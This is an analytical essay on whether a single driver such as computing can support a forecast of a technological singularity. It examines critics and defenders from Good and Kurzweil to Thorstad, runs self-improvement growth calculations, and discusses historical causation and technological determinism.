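# Can one driver, such as computing, carry a forecast of a technological singularity?

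## What does it mean to say that a singularity forecast rests on one factor?

A technological singularity is a proposed future period in which machine intelligence makes change so fast that earlier trends and expectations stop applying. The word comes from mathematics, where a singularity is a point at which a formula breaks down, for instance because its value becomes infinite. Its best-known early use for human affairs is in Ulam's (1958) obituary of his friend, the mathematician John von Neumann, *John von Neumann 1903-1957*. Ulam recalled a conversation between them about accelerating technology and changes in "the mode of human life", which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity" in history, though he did not mention computers or machine intelligence in that sentence.

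In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British statistician I. J. Good imagined a machine that outdoes people at every intellectual task. Designing machines is one of those tasks, so such a machine could design a better one, which would start a runaway process that Good called an "intelligence explosion". The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge later connected this idea to the singularity. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, and he based this largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware.

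The inventor Ray Kurzweil popularized the idea. *The Six Epochs*, the opening chapter of his book *The Singularity Is Near* (Kurzweil, 2005), describes a period of technological change so rapid and deep that it transforms human life irreversibly. Growth stays finite in his account, though it would look vertical to people without technological enhancement.

Good, Vinge and Kurzweil each start from rapid improvement in one factor, computing or machine intelligence, and infer that society as a whole will be transformed. In this debate, a driver is a factor whose change causes change in other parts of society. In a single-factor model one driver determines the outcome, while in a multi-factor model several drivers act together and the effect of each can depend on the others. Critics of the singularity have long said that societies change through several drivers acting together, so no single trend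 can support the forecast. Some of them suspect that the forecast assumes technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and determines the form of society.

### The objection in its holders' own terms

For *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea, and 13 did. One of them was Max More, a philosopher and an early advocate of using technology to overcome human biological limits. He did not oppose the idea, but he expected a surge rather than a singularity. He argued that a superintelligence would need money and the cooperation of people, companies and other machines to change the world. It would also have to wait for its experiments to finish, so it would mostly move at the pace of the slower organisations around it.

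More made the point again four years later in a debate with Kurzweil, *Max More and Ray Kurzweil on the Singularity* (More and Kurzweil, 2002). He complained that many forecasters take "a purely technical approach" and ignore economic, political, cultural and psychological factors. He had watched companies fail with customer relations software that worked, because they had not changed their procedures or their employees' incentives to fit it. From cases like this he drew the general rule that different parts of technology and society advance at different rates, and the slower ones hold back the faster.

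Kurzweil agreed that progress is uneven but denied that laggards slow the leaders. Some farmers still plough with oxen, he answered, and that has not slowed Intel's chip designers. This answer works for laggards that the leader can do without, but a chip maker needs electricity, customers and trained engineers, and a shortage of any of these could slow it down. The two men's estimates for the transition were close, with More's best guess the middle of the century and Kurzweil's about 2045. More thought the drag might delay it by two years or twenty, and he admitted that he had no formal model of this. His objection concerned speed and timing, and he did not dispute the eventual transformation.

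In *Singular Simplicity*, an essay for the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, the philosopher of science Alfred Nordmann (2008) called the singularity story "sweeping, dramatic, simple--and wrong". He objected mainly to enthusiasts applying the curve of Moore's law to biotechnology, nanotechnology and the sciences of the mind. Moore's law, the doubling of computing power every 18 to 24 months, describes semiconductors, and it does so partly because the industry adopted it as a plan and spent vast sums on meeting it. Nordmann's best example is the "lab on a chip", a device that runs many tests on a single drop of blood. The number of measurements per drop has risen sharply, but doctors already have more data than they can use. To detect a disease long before it strikes, they would also need great advances in systems biology, pathology and physiology.

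He also disputed that technology is accelerating. His grandmother, who lived from the 1880s to the 1960s, saw the arrival of electric light, cars, aeroplanes and antibiotics, whereas he, born in 1956, had seen mainly the computer and the contraceptive pill. This comparison is the weakest part of the essay because the result depends on which inventions one lists, but the lab-on-a-chip example does not rely on it.

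Two biologists, Sharov and Gordon (2013), made the objection most explicitly. In *Life Before Earth*, they wrote that a forecast of the singularity is flawed if it is based on "trends within a single technology", in this case computer speed. They gave a reason that More and Nordmann had not, which is that money goes to whichever industry currently limits growth. That industry improves very fast until it is no longer the bottleneck, and then the money goes elsewhere. On this view, the technology improving fastest today is a poor guide to the future, because its rapid improvement lasts only while it limits growth. Sharov and Gordon thought computing had already passed this point and become a cheap commodity, a judgement that looks wrong now that AI developers compete for chips. They also listed factors that counteract technology, including shrinking populations, unemployment, environmental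 damage and war.

Oddly, Sharov and Gordon's own main result extrapolates one exponential trend. They measured the complexity of organisms by the length of functional, non-repeated DNA in the genome, and found that it doubled about every 376 million years. Extrapolating back to a single base pair, the smallest unit of DNA, takes about 26 doublings and puts the origin of life 9.7 billion years ago, give or take 2.5 billion. The Earth is 4.5 billion years old, so they concluded that life began somewhere else. They offered mechanisms for a steady rate. For example, a larger genome supplies more raw material for new genes and more roles for those genes to fill. They also conceded that the measure fails at the upper end, where it rates mice and humans as equally complex. Sharov and Gordon reject the use of one technology's growth as a stand-in for the growth of a whole civilisation, but given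 their own method, they cannot object to single trends as such.

### One premise, one cause, one number

Saying that a singularity forecast rests on a single factor can mean that its argument has one premise, that it assumes history has one cause, or that it assumes one number is enough to measure change. Critics who raise this objection tend not to distinguish these meanings.

A forecast can have a single premise, concern something with a single cause, or need only a single measure, and any one of these can be true without the others. Suppose the mayor of a port forecasts growth of 10 per cent over the next decade because the population has grown by about that much in every decade for a century. His only premise is that the old rate will continue, but the growth has several causes (the harbour, the railway, cheap land), and a head count cannot show that the town has turned from fishing to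 banking. In a mining town where everything depends on the mine, decline has one cause. Forecasting it still takes several premises, including that the ore is running out and that the price will not rise enough to pay for deeper digging. No single number would capture the decline either, because wages, health and house prices would fall at different speeds. In a third town, an official wants to know only whether the school is big enough. The number of children measures everything that matters for her purpose, but births, migration and house-building all affect it, and her forecast needs an assumption about each.

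Sorted this way, the critics reject different claims. Max More denies that there is one cause. Nordmann, when he criticizes forecasters for borrowing Moore's law, denies that one premise is enough to support the forecast. Sharov and Gordon deny that computer speed is the right measure and propose their own.

Kurzweil himself calls it an error to reason from "a single trend" as if nothing else will change. His example is the fear that longer lives will exhaust the world's resources, which he thinks ignores the wealth that nanotechnology and AI would create. In the debate with More, he cited trends in communications, miniaturisation, brain research and the size of the economy as well as in computing, so he did not rely on only one number. It is harder to defend him against the objection that he assumes one cause, because he held that information technology fuels economic growth, and that two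 world wars and the Great Depression hardly disturbed the underlying trends.

Even if an argument really does have only one premise, that does not make it weak. Each premise that a conclusion needs is one more thing that can be false. If each premise independently has a 90 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all of them are true is 90 per cent with one premise, 59 per cent with five and 35 per cent with ten.

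Alternative routes have the opposite effect, because only one has to succeed. Vinge named four routes to superhuman intelligence: computers, large networks together with their users, close links between people and machines, and biological improvement of the brain. He took their number as a further reason for confidence. If each had an independent 30 per cent chance (an invented figure), the chance that at least one would succeed would be 76 per cent. But the routes are not independent, since by Vinge's own account the first three depend largely on better hardware. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that hardware improves enough, and that each of those three routes has a 60 per cent chance if hardware does improve enough and no chance otherwise. Each still has a 30 per cent chance overall, but the chance that at least one of the four succeeds drops to about 63 per cent. A forecast that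 lists four routes can therefore still depend mostly on one factor.

A list of premises may also be short because the forecaster has left something out. "Computing will keep improving, so society will be transformed" also needs the premise that nothing between the chip and society blocks the effect. This is the gap More and Nordmann found, and it is a better objection than the one about numbers. Examining possible obstacles does not weaken a forecast the way an extra premise does, because the forecaster was already assuming something about them, usually that they would have no effect.

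Adding factors to a forecast can speed up the predicted growth as well as slow it. In the debate with More, Kurzweil set out a simple model in which computing power and the knowledge of how to build computers feed each other, producing exponential growth. When he added growing expenditure on computing as a second factor, the rate of growth itself rose over time. The roboticist Hans Moravec had suggested to him that separate innovations multiply each other's effects. A better algorithm might halve the computation that a task needs, a better chip layout might double what the same components can do, and a better manufacturing process might double the number of components in a given space. Together they yield an eightfold gain, whereas adding the three gains would give only a fourfold one. Moravec also noted that new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete, in which case the gains do not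 multiply in full.

Even a model with several factors can produce explosive growth. In *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, Hanson (1998) explained growth by the supply of and demand for investment capital, with technology setting the demand and human nature the supply. His model has a slow mode, in which people's impatience to consume limits investment, and a fast mode, in which only the world's wealth limits it. Ten years later, in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, he wrote that human-level machine intelligence would be enough to produce a revolutionary speed-up. So someone can believe that many factors govern the economy and also that a large change in one of them could transform it, which means that showing history has many causes doesn't by itself show the forecast is wrong.

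### Measuring change in a whole economy

The choice of number matters a great deal because the candidates grow at such different rates. Kurzweil rarely converted his curves into forecasts of national income, according to *Kurzweilomics revisited*, an essay from the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank. In 2001, though, he mentioned growth of 3.5 per cent a year as the "speed limit" that policymakers then assumed for the economy. The table compares that rate with doubling times from both sides of the dispute and shows how much growth each implies over twenty years.

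| Measure | Doubling time | Growth over 20 years | Source of the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processor performance per dollar | about 1 year | about 1,000,000-fold | More and Kurzweil |
| Productivity of software developers | about 6 years | about 10-fold | More and Kurzweil |
| Scientific publications, 1900 to 1960 | 15 years | about 2.5-fold | Sharov and Gordon |
| Economic output at 3.5% a year | about 20 years | 2-fold | FAI |
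| Patents | about 25 years | about 1.7-fold | Sharov and Gordon |

None of these is the true speed of change. We learn little about what publications contain by counting them, or about what people do with processors by measuring the processors' performance. Economists usually start from output, because it covers the whole economy, and then ask where its growth came from.

Their standard method is growth accounting, which splits economic growth into the parts due to more labour, more capital (machines, buildings, software) and higher productivity. Suppose output grows by 3 per cent in a year, capital by 3 per cent and hours of work by 1.5 per cent. Suppose also that a third of all income goes to the owners of capital and two thirds to workers; economists use these shares as weights. Capital then contributes a third of 3 per cent, which is 1 point, and labour contributes two thirds of 1.5 per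 cent, which is also 1 point. That leaves 1 point of growth that neither explains. Economists call this remainder the growth of total factor productivity, or TFP. In symbols, with *g* for a growth rate and *a* for capital's share of income:

*g*(TFP) = *g*(output) − *a* × *g*(capital) − (1 − *a*) × *g*(labour)

TFP is a remainder, so it covers everything the other two terms miss, including new inventions, better management, better laws, and errors in the data. It does not measure technology alone, still less computing. Cheaper computers can raise the capital term when firms buy more of them, and can also raise TFP when firms reorganise their work around them. If the reorganisation takes ten years, the cost of the computers will appear in the accounts ten years before most of the gain in TFP.

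## How is the strongest case for a single driver made?

A firm that buys computers today may wait ten years for most of the productivity gain, because people have to reorganise their work around the machines. Anyone who forecasts a transformed society from faster computing has to explain why such human delays will stop mattering. Good, Vinge and Kurzweil give related explanations, in which the decisive change comes when machines take over the work of making better machines.

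### From better machines to a changed society

Good's argument is the shortest. It has four steps, and each needs something besides computing.

1. People build a machine that outdoes every human at every intellectual task. Faster chips may help, but someone also has to find the right software.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual task, so the machine does it better than its own designers did. This holds only if design is mostly thinking and depends little on testing prototypes.
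3. The machine designs a better one, and somebody builds it. Building takes materials, energy, money and permission.
4. The new machine does the same, and intelligence climbs far above the human level. The next improvement must not be so much harder to find than the last that the process dies out.

Vinge gave a reason to expect the advances to come quickly.

1. Natural selection solves problems by trying out variations on living animals, which takes many generations.
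2. People solve many problems far faster, because they can imagine the result of an action and drop the bad ideas. Their mental picture has to be accurate enough to replace most real trials.
3. Machines could run such simulations at much higher speeds than brains. Computing enters the argument only here, and the machines need good models of the world as well.
4. The time between advances therefore shrinks, and changes that people expected to take a million years might happen in the 21st century. This follows only if thinking takes up most of the time between advances. If a drug trial lasts five years, a faster thinker still waits five years for the result.

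Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, tried to cover the whole distance from the price of computation to social life.

1. Each generation of technology supplies tools for making the next, and success attracts more money. Investors have to keep paying, and the problems must not become harder faster than the tools improve.
2. Computing therefore becomes cheaper at a rising rate. Kurzweil plotted 49 calculators and computers and found that the speed a fixed sum could buy doubled every three years from 1910 to 1950, every two years from 1950 to 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. He counted five successive methods, from electromechanical calculators to integrated circuits, and assumed that a sixth would arrive when the fifth ran out.
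3. Memory, communications, DNA sequencing and miniaturisation follow the same law. They have to keep improving by their own means too, since cheap computing alone will not lay cables or sequence genes.
4. Computers match the processing power of the brain, which he put at 20 million billion calculations per second, and researchers learn the brain's methods by scanning it. He called the hardware necessary but not sufficient, so progress in neuroscience is a separate premise.
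5. A machine with human-level ability soon overtakes people, because it runs faster and can copy what it has learned to other machines.
6. Machine intelligence then transforms economic and social life. People have to adopt it, and their institutions have to let them.

Kurzweil wrote that the singularity would come from the "interplay and myriad synergies" of many technologies, not from computation alone. But in his account they all improve through the same feedback, so if it weakened, they would probably all slow down.

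### When the researchers run on the machines

The neatest version of the case is a short calculation. The AI researcher Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode*, traces it to Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, who published it in 1985, and quotes a later wording by the AI writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. Suppose that computing speed doubles after every two years of research. Then suppose that programs as able as human researchers take over the research. They still need two years of their own subjective time for each doubling, but they run on the computers they are improving. After the first doubling they live through two subjective years in one calendar year, after the second in six months, and so on. The calendar intervals add up to a finite total:

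2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2 / (1 − ½) = 4 years

After *n* doublings, 4(1 − 1/2ⁿ) years have passed, so after *t* years the machines run 4/(4 − *t*) times as fast as at the start. They are 2 times as fast after two years, 4 times after three and 8 times after three and a half. The formula has a mathematical singularity at four years, where it divides by zero. Hutter expects the laws of physics to stop the process before then, but he thinks today's computers are so far from physical limits that the result could still be drastic.

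The calculation counts only thinking time. Suppose each doubling also needs a fixed *d* years for engineers to run experiments or build a factory, and faster thinking cannot shorten this. The time for *n* doublings becomes 4(1 − 1/2ⁿ) + *nd* years. The second term grows without limit as *n* increases, so speed does not become infinite by any finite date.

| Doublings | Gain in speed | Human researchers | Machine researchers, thinking only | With 6 fixed months per doubling | With 1 fixed year per doubling |
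|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2-fold | 2 years | 2 years | 2.5 years | 3 years |
| 5 | 32-fold | 10 years | 3.9 years | 6.4 years | 8.9 years |
| 10 | about 1,000-fold | 20 years | 4.0 years | 9.0 years | 14.0 years |
| 20 | about 1,000,000-fold | 40 years | 4.0 years | 14.0 years | 24.0 years |

The fixed period turns the explosion into ordinary exponential growth, with a doubling time that approaches *d*. Growth is still much faster than before. If each doubling needs six months of factory work, a millionfold gain takes 14 years instead of 40. So Max More's point that experiments and organisations take time rules out a literal singularity, but not a very large speed-up in computing.

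A defender can also deny that the factory period is fixed. Hutter grants that factories must still make the hardware, but he expects the machines to design better factory equipment at an accelerating pace. If the first factory period lasts six months and each later one is 10 per cent shorter, all the periods together last 5 years, and speed again becomes infinite after 9 years. If some stage can never take less than a month, the speed stays finite.

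The calculation also concerns speed alone. Vinge himself conceded that speeding up a dog's mind would not teach it to play chess.

### Intelligence as a source of other factors

More's objection treats technology, money, labour and organisation as separate things, any of which can run short. The best reply is that intelligence can produce or replace them. A machine that can do any intellectual work could itself be the engineer, the manager and the researcher, whereas a cheap computer cannot hire engineers or reorganise a company.

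The companies in More's example failed even though their software worked, because they had not changed their procedures or incentives. An intelligent machine could find the fault and redesign the procedures, and if the company refused, a competitor run by machines might take its customers. More said that a superintelligence would need money, but it could earn this by selling its work. Kurzweil imagined a thousand scientists, each a thousand times more intelligent than today's and a thousand times faster, for whom one year would be like a millennium. On this view, any shortage is a problem for these scientists to solve, so listing many factors does not show that any of them will hold the machines back for long.

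The reply is convincing for factors that consist mainly of human thought, such as research, design and much of management. It is less convincing for electricity or copper. A machine can design a power station, or a chip that needs less power, but someone still has to dig the foundations or build robots to dig them. Permission can be a non-technical obstacle, because a landowner may refuse to sell, though a machine might persuade him or find another site. In all these cases, producing the missing factor takes time, which corresponds to *d* in the calculation above.

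The reply also changes the driver to intelligence, so falling computer prices support the argument only if cheaper computing leads to machines with that range of ability.

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher Thorstad (2024) lists the philosophers David Chalmers and Nick Bostrom and the computer scientist Stuart Russell among the defenders of an intelligence explosion. He considers such an explosion improbable, but he also cites surveys, the latest from 2022, in which a sizeable minority of AI researchers endorsed the idea.

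### Do improvements get harder to find?

In a 1998 comment on Vinge, Hanson disputed the idea that smarter minds must produce still smarter minds at a faster rate. He imagined an engineer whose job is to repeatedly make itself 1 per cent smarter. If the job always stayed equally hard, each round would take about 1 per cent less time than the one before, and the engineer would reach infinite intelligence after 101 times the length of the first round. But the job gets harder, because engineers make the easy improvements first. Schools likewise teach the most valuable ideas early, and factory workers improve more slowly as they gain experience. Hanson added that computers had for decades made chip designers more capable without accelerating Moore's law, because chips had become harder to design.

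The speed-doubling calculation can take this into account. If each doubling needs *g* times as much subjective work as the last, and the researchers think twice as fast after each one, then each calendar interval is *g*/2 times the one before. The total is 4/(2 − *g*) years if *g* is below 2. With *g* at 1.5, the explosion takes 8 years instead of 4. With *g* at 2, every doubling takes two years, as it did with human researchers. With *g* above 2, progress slows down.

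Thorstad cites research by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues that gives a rough value for *g*. The productivity of semiconductor research fell 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, so each doubling under Moore's law needed about 18 times as much research at the end of the period as at the start. At one doubling every two years, the research needed grew by about 14 per cent per doubling. Putting *g* = 1.14 into the formula gives 4.7 years. Ideas did become harder to find, but at that rate the explosion would be delayed by only about eight months.

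This result depends on faster thinking fully replacing everything that went into chip research, including laboratories and equipment. It also assumes that the 14 per cent stays constant, and Thorstad gives good reasons to doubt that. The transistors in the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom, denser chips are hard to keep cool, and new plants cost billions of dollars. These physical limits and the slow steps in manufacturing are a bigger problem for the argument than the historical decline in research productivity. In drug research, another of Thorstad's examples, the number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion dollars of research fell from over forty in the 1950s to less than one in the 2000s. Drug research has the further handicap that new drugs do not make the researchers think faster.

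Self-improvement could also fade out. The technologist and novelist Ramez Naam, in *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, supposes that the difficulty of designing a mind rises with the square of its intelligence. A machine twice as intelligent as the team that built it could then design a successor about 40 per cent more intelligent than itself. That successor could improve on itself by only 19 per cent, and all the gains from the first successor onward would at most double the first machine's intelligence. Naam bases the square on an analogy with other hard computations, and his example leaves out the possibility that the machine works longer or makes copies of itself. But it does show that a machine can improve itself at every step without runaway growth.

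Chalmers and Bostrom try to show that the difficulty of improvement will stay low. Chalmers proposes that any increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. His evidence is that Alan Turing, who was not vastly more capable than an average person, helped to design the computer, while the average person designed nothing comparable. Thorstad answers that one case from the beginning of computing, when easy discoveries were still available, is weak evidence about the hundredth round of improvement. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing but unable to do what he did.

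Bostrom calculates how fast a system's intelligence grows by dividing the effort applied to improving it by its resistance to improvement. If effort rises in proportion to intelligence and resistance stays constant, growth is exponential. If resistance instead falls as intelligence rises, growth is hyperbolic, meaning that the formula reaches infinity at a finite date, which is 18 months away in Bostrom's example. He based the assumption of falling resistance on a doubling of capacity every 18 months under roughly constant effort, in line with Moore's law and gains in software. But the effort behind Moore's law was rising steeply, as the 18-fold figure shows, so Thorstad is right that this history cannot support hyperbolic growth.

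Thorstad is less persuasive when he argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power. He cites a study of chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil exploration, in which exponential increases in computation brought only linear gains in performance. But the chess and Go results use Elo ratings, where every 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds of winning by ten, so a linear gain in Elo is an exponential gain in the odds. Nobody has a natural unit of intelligence for deciding which scale to use. This is also a problem for the other side, since "a thousand times more intelligent" has no clear meaning without such a unit.

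Hanson's second criticism was that if calculation becomes cheaper once, economic output jumps once but has no reason to grow faster afterwards. A defender can answer that machines which keep improving machines would bring one jump after another, though this again depends on how hard the next improvement is. Hanson's own comment suggests a better answer. He expected spurts of growth once workers no longer had to reproduce at a biological pace. Raising and training an engineer takes more than twenty years, while a factory could make computers able to run an engineer as software in far less time. Machine intelligence could speed up growth in this way without being smarter than a person.

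### Curves that level off

The physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, argues that nothing in nature grows exponentially for long. Growth usually follows an S-curve, because its rate depends both on how much growth has already happened and on how much room is left:

*X*(*t*) = *M* / (1 + e^(−*a*(*t* − *t*₀)))

Here *M* is the ceiling, *t*₀ the midpoint and *a* the steepness. The early part of the curve looks exponential. At 13 per cent of the ceiling, the matching exponential is only 15 per cent above the S-curve. Modis looked at American oil production, transistors per chip and world population, and judged that each began to affect society seriously when it reached 7 to 13 per cent of its ceiling. He reasoned that if computing has reached that stage, it can grow by a factor of 14 at most.

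But Modis had to know or assume the ceiling to place that point. Until a curve begins to bend, the data fit a ceiling ten times higher and a ceiling a million times higher about equally well. His forecast that the number of transistors on a chip would rise at most another eightfold has already failed. The Intel chip he marked on his graph for 2012 had about 3 billion transistors, and eight times that is about 24 billion. Thorstad gives 114 billion for the best circuits of 2022.

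In a reply printed with Modis's chapter, Kurzweil said that he too had argued that each method of computing follows an S-curve and levels off. But the next method then takes over, he said, and calculations per second per dollar keep rising. Modis had anticipated this and argued that a chain of S-curves is itself part of a larger S-curve. Kurzweil agreed that physics sets a final limit but put it trillions of times above the present level. Vinge's reply is more useful because it doesn't depend on endless growth. He asked how much computation and software it takes to surpass human intelligence, and whether progress will get that far. If it will, a limit beyond that point does not prevent the transition.

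Modis also collected the data behind one of Kurzweil's central graphs, a list of 28 milestones from the Big Bang to the internet. The gaps between them shrink, and when Modis fitted an exponential to the amount of change at each milestone, the later gaps roughly halved each time. Gaps that keep halving add up to a finite total, as in the speed-doubling calculation, and the fit predicted infinite change by about 2022. His preferred S-curve puts the next milestone in 2033. The year 2022 has passed without infinite change, which counts against the exponential, but the list is a poor test of either curve. Modis admitted that one of his 15 sources consisted of his own guesses and that people remember recent events better than distant ones.

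Modis's remaining argument is that societies restrain dangerous trends, often without anyone planning it. He cites deaths from car accidents in the United States, which stayed near 24 per 100,000 people a year from the 1920s for more than half a century, although the number of cars kept growing. He gives no mechanism that would carry over from road deaths to machine intelligence, but a chart of computing power does leave out factors such as laws and public resistance.

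### Software

In *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011), Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves argued that software would limit what faster hardware could achieve. The research group AI Impacts summarizes their reasoning in *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near*. Human-level AI needs software as well as fast computers, and there are three ways to get it: understand the brain in detail, copy a brain, or build something equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves thought none of these was likely to succeed by 2045. Brain science advances irregularly and is slowed by what they called a "complexity brake", meaning that each level of understanding reveals a more complicated one beneath it. Copying a brain requires knowing how its parts behave, and AI research seemed to them slow and far from the goal.

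AI Impacts objected that Allen and Greaves offered too little evidence about rates of progress to support a date. Kurzweil's case had a similar gap. According to AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, he expected that the understanding needed for software would grow exponentially, but he did not measure its progress in years or compare it with hardware progress.

In his reply to Modis, Kurzweil gave one measurement. A production-planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve with the computers and methods of 1988 took about one minute in 2003. Faster processors sped up the solution by a factor of about 1,000, and better algorithms by about 43,000. This shows that software can improve faster than hardware, but production planning is a precisely defined problem, whereas nobody could say in advance what an algorithm for general intelligence had to do.

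Since 2011 the third route has advanced much faster than Allen and Greaves expected. Without a detailed theory of the brain, developers trained large neural networks on huge collections of text, images and code, and the resulting systems now write software and prove mathematical theorems. Allen and Greaves were right that hardware alone is not enough, but they treated software as something people would have to work out separately. Much of the ability of these systems comes from training, which uses enormous amounts of computation. Computing is therefore a stronger driver than they supposed, though not the only one. Thorstad points out that in the leading studies of how such systems improve, a shortage of data or another key input can limit the gains from the rest.

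## Has one technology ever remade a society?

Progress in AI needs both chips and data, so it is hard to say which causes it. Historians have the same difficulty explaining the rise of feudalism or the spread of the factory. They have also tested some famous claims that a single invention remade a society. The closest precedents for computing are steam, railways and electricity.

### Causes that need each other

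The philosopher J. L. Mackie's *Causes and Conditions* (1965) discusses a house fire that investigators attribute to a short circuit. They know that the house could have caught fire without it, for instance if somebody had knocked over an oil stove. They also know that the short circuit was not enough by itself, because the fire needed flammable material nearby and no sprinkler in the right place. Mackie called such a cause an INUS condition, an *i*nsufficient but *n*ecessary part of a condition that is itself *u*nnecessary but *s*ufficient.

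In his notation, an event P happens if and only if

(A and X) or Y

Here A is the short circuit, X is the other conditions that must accompany it, and Y is all the other ways the fire could have started. A is an INUS condition if neither A nor X is enough alone. Saying that A caused P on a particular occasion usually implies that A happened, X was in place and nothing in Y was present.

More and Nordmann found that singularity forecasts omit a premise. In this notation, the premise is that X, which includes energy, law and business, will be in place when it is needed.

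Mackie added that the answer to a causal question depends on what one takes for granted. The virus is a good answer to why some people catch influenza and others do not, unless all of them have been exposed to the virus. Similarly, steam is a reasonable answer to why Britain produced more in 1870 than in 1770, but a poor one to why Britain industrialised before France, where people could also buy steam engines.

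Even when everyone agrees on the causes of a change, there may be no answer to which mattered most. The psychologist Donald Hebb made this point in 1958 about the claim that intelligence is 80 per cent heredity and 20 per cent environment. He compared it to asking how much of a field's area comes from its width. A field 3 metres wide and 4 metres long covers 12 square metres, and no part of that area comes from the length or the width alone.

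Tredoux (2019), in *The Nature and Nurture of Rectangles*, objects that two things can be equally essential without being equally important. He is right about comparisons between fields, since length explains all the differences in area among fields of the same width. He is less convincing about a single field measuring 4 metres by 3. He holds that the longer side contributes more because 4 is greater than 3, but an extra metre on the shorter side adds 4 square metres, while an extra metre on the longer side adds only 3. In any case, steam engines and property law have no common unit of measurement, as the sides of a field do.

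The growth of a field's area is easier to divide between length and width than the area itself. If the length doubles and the width increases by 10 per cent, the area grows 2.2-fold. Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition (log 2.2 = log 2 + log 1.1), and on that scale the length accounts for 88 per cent of the growth. Growth accounting divides economic growth in much the same way. But the division does not show what would have happened without one of the changes. If both sides of a 3-by-4-metre field double, the area rises from 12 to 48 square metres, a gain of 36. If either side had stayed the same, the area would have reached only 24, a loss of 24. The losses for the two sides add up to 48, more than the whole gain.

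The philosopher Robert Northcott (2012), in *Partial Explanations in Social Science*, measures the strength of a cause by this kind of comparison, subtracting the outcome without the cause from the outcome with it while keeping everything else the same. He warns that when causes interact, their strengths are not shares of a fixed total. At Waterloo in 1815, the British and the Prussians defeated Napoleon together. If neither could have won alone, removing either army turns victory into defeat, so both causes have the same strength, even if one army was ten times as large as the other.

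Baron, Beebee and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Did Each of the Authors of This Paper Causally Contribute*, deny that causation between particular events comes in degrees. If two people poison a lake, one may cause more pollution than the other without being a cause to a greater degree. They would therefore reject the question whether nationalism was more of a cause of the First World War than militarism. On either view, a historian does better to choose a specific effect and ask how large it would have been without the cause. Economic historians have done this for railways.

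### Do machines make history?

Karl Marx wrote the most quoted sentence of technological determinism in *The Poverty of Philosophy* (1847). He said that the hand-mill "gives you society with the feudal lord" and the steam-mill gives you society with the industrial capitalist. In *Do Machines Make History?* (1967), the economist Robert Heilbroner split this into two claims: that technology develops in a fixed order, and that each stage imposes a particular kind of society.

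Heilbroner accepted the first claim, though he knew of no empirical studies that had tested it. He argued that inventors often make the same discovery independently, that large leaps are rare, and that experts can predict the general direction of technology decades ahead. He also thought the order was fixed because people cannot apply knowledge they lack or build what their industries cannot make. Hero of Alexandria described a steam-driven toy in antiquity, but a useful steam engine needs large iron cylinders that fit their pistons closely, and James Watt and his partner Matthew Boulton had great trouble making them.

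Heilbroner accepted only part of the second claim. Medieval craftsmen could work at home and choose their hours, whereas steam-driven machinery needed workers who came to the factory on a schedule, and managers to supervise them. But the Soviet Union ran much the same machinery without capitalists. Heilbroner thought Marx would have been closer to the truth if he had written that the steam-mill gives you the industrial manager. The evidence for other supposed effects of machines is weak. For example, engineers credited the typewriter with bringing women into offices, yet Japan had women office workers and hardly any typewriters.

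Society also influences which machines people adopt. Manufacturers tried interchangeable parts in France and then in England, but the method became established in the United States, where the government supported it, labour was expensive and there were no guild traditions. Heilbroner concluded that technology looks like an independent force mainly in one period of history, when markets encourage invention and governments have little control over the results. On this account, capitalism and the steam-mill helped to produce each other. Capitalism came first, but that alone does not make it the more important cause. In Northcott's example, an early cause raises the probability of an event from 0.1 to 0.2, and a later one raises it from 0.2 to 0.7.

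Heilbroner's essay reappeared in *Does Technology Drive History?* (Smith, 1994), a collection whose publisher reports that historians who look closely at the origins of technologies mostly regard them as social products. In the same book, the political scientist Bruce Bimber distinguished three things that people call technological determinism:

- In the normative version, people let efficiency override their other values when they make decisions about technology.
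- In the nomological version, from the Greek word for law, technology and the laws of nature allow only one course of history.
- In the version about unintended consequences, technology has effects that nobody planned.

According to *"Does Technology Drive History?": A Brief Review*, Bimber thought only the nomological version of technological determinism, in which laws allow just one outcome, deserved the name, and he found it implausible as a theory of history. This definition makes determinism easy to reject. A singularity forecast does not need a law of history, because one outcome can be very likely even if others are possible.

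The philosopher Daniel Little argues for conjunctural causes, which are separate conditions that produce a result when they come together. His *Thomas Hughes on electric power as a sociotechnical system* (2020) draws on *Networks of Power*, Hughes's 1983 history of electrification. Edison built his system on direct current and the industry later chose alternating current, but engineers could probably have made either work. Finance, newspapers and the outlook of engineering schools influenced the choice. Local politics also affected the number and size of power stations. Chicago and Berlin had a few large ones in the centre, while London, with its many separate authorities, had numerous small ones.

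Hughes thought that people become less free to choose a technology's course as it matures. Early on, social pressures can easily change that course. Later, engineers have learned one way of working, factories make parts for the technology and banks have lent money to it, so it becomes very hard to replace. Hughes called this technological momentum. By this reasoning, computing should be hard to divert by now, but momentum only keeps a technology on its course and gives no reason to expect it to accelerate.

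Scholars disagree about technological determinism partly because they study history at different scales. The historian Thomas Misa reviewed ten years of writing on the subject and found that scholars working on a large scale gave machines a causal role, while those working close up did not. Business historians often explained the modern corporation by its technology, but labour historians described workers who changed or rejected the machines that managers wanted to introduce.

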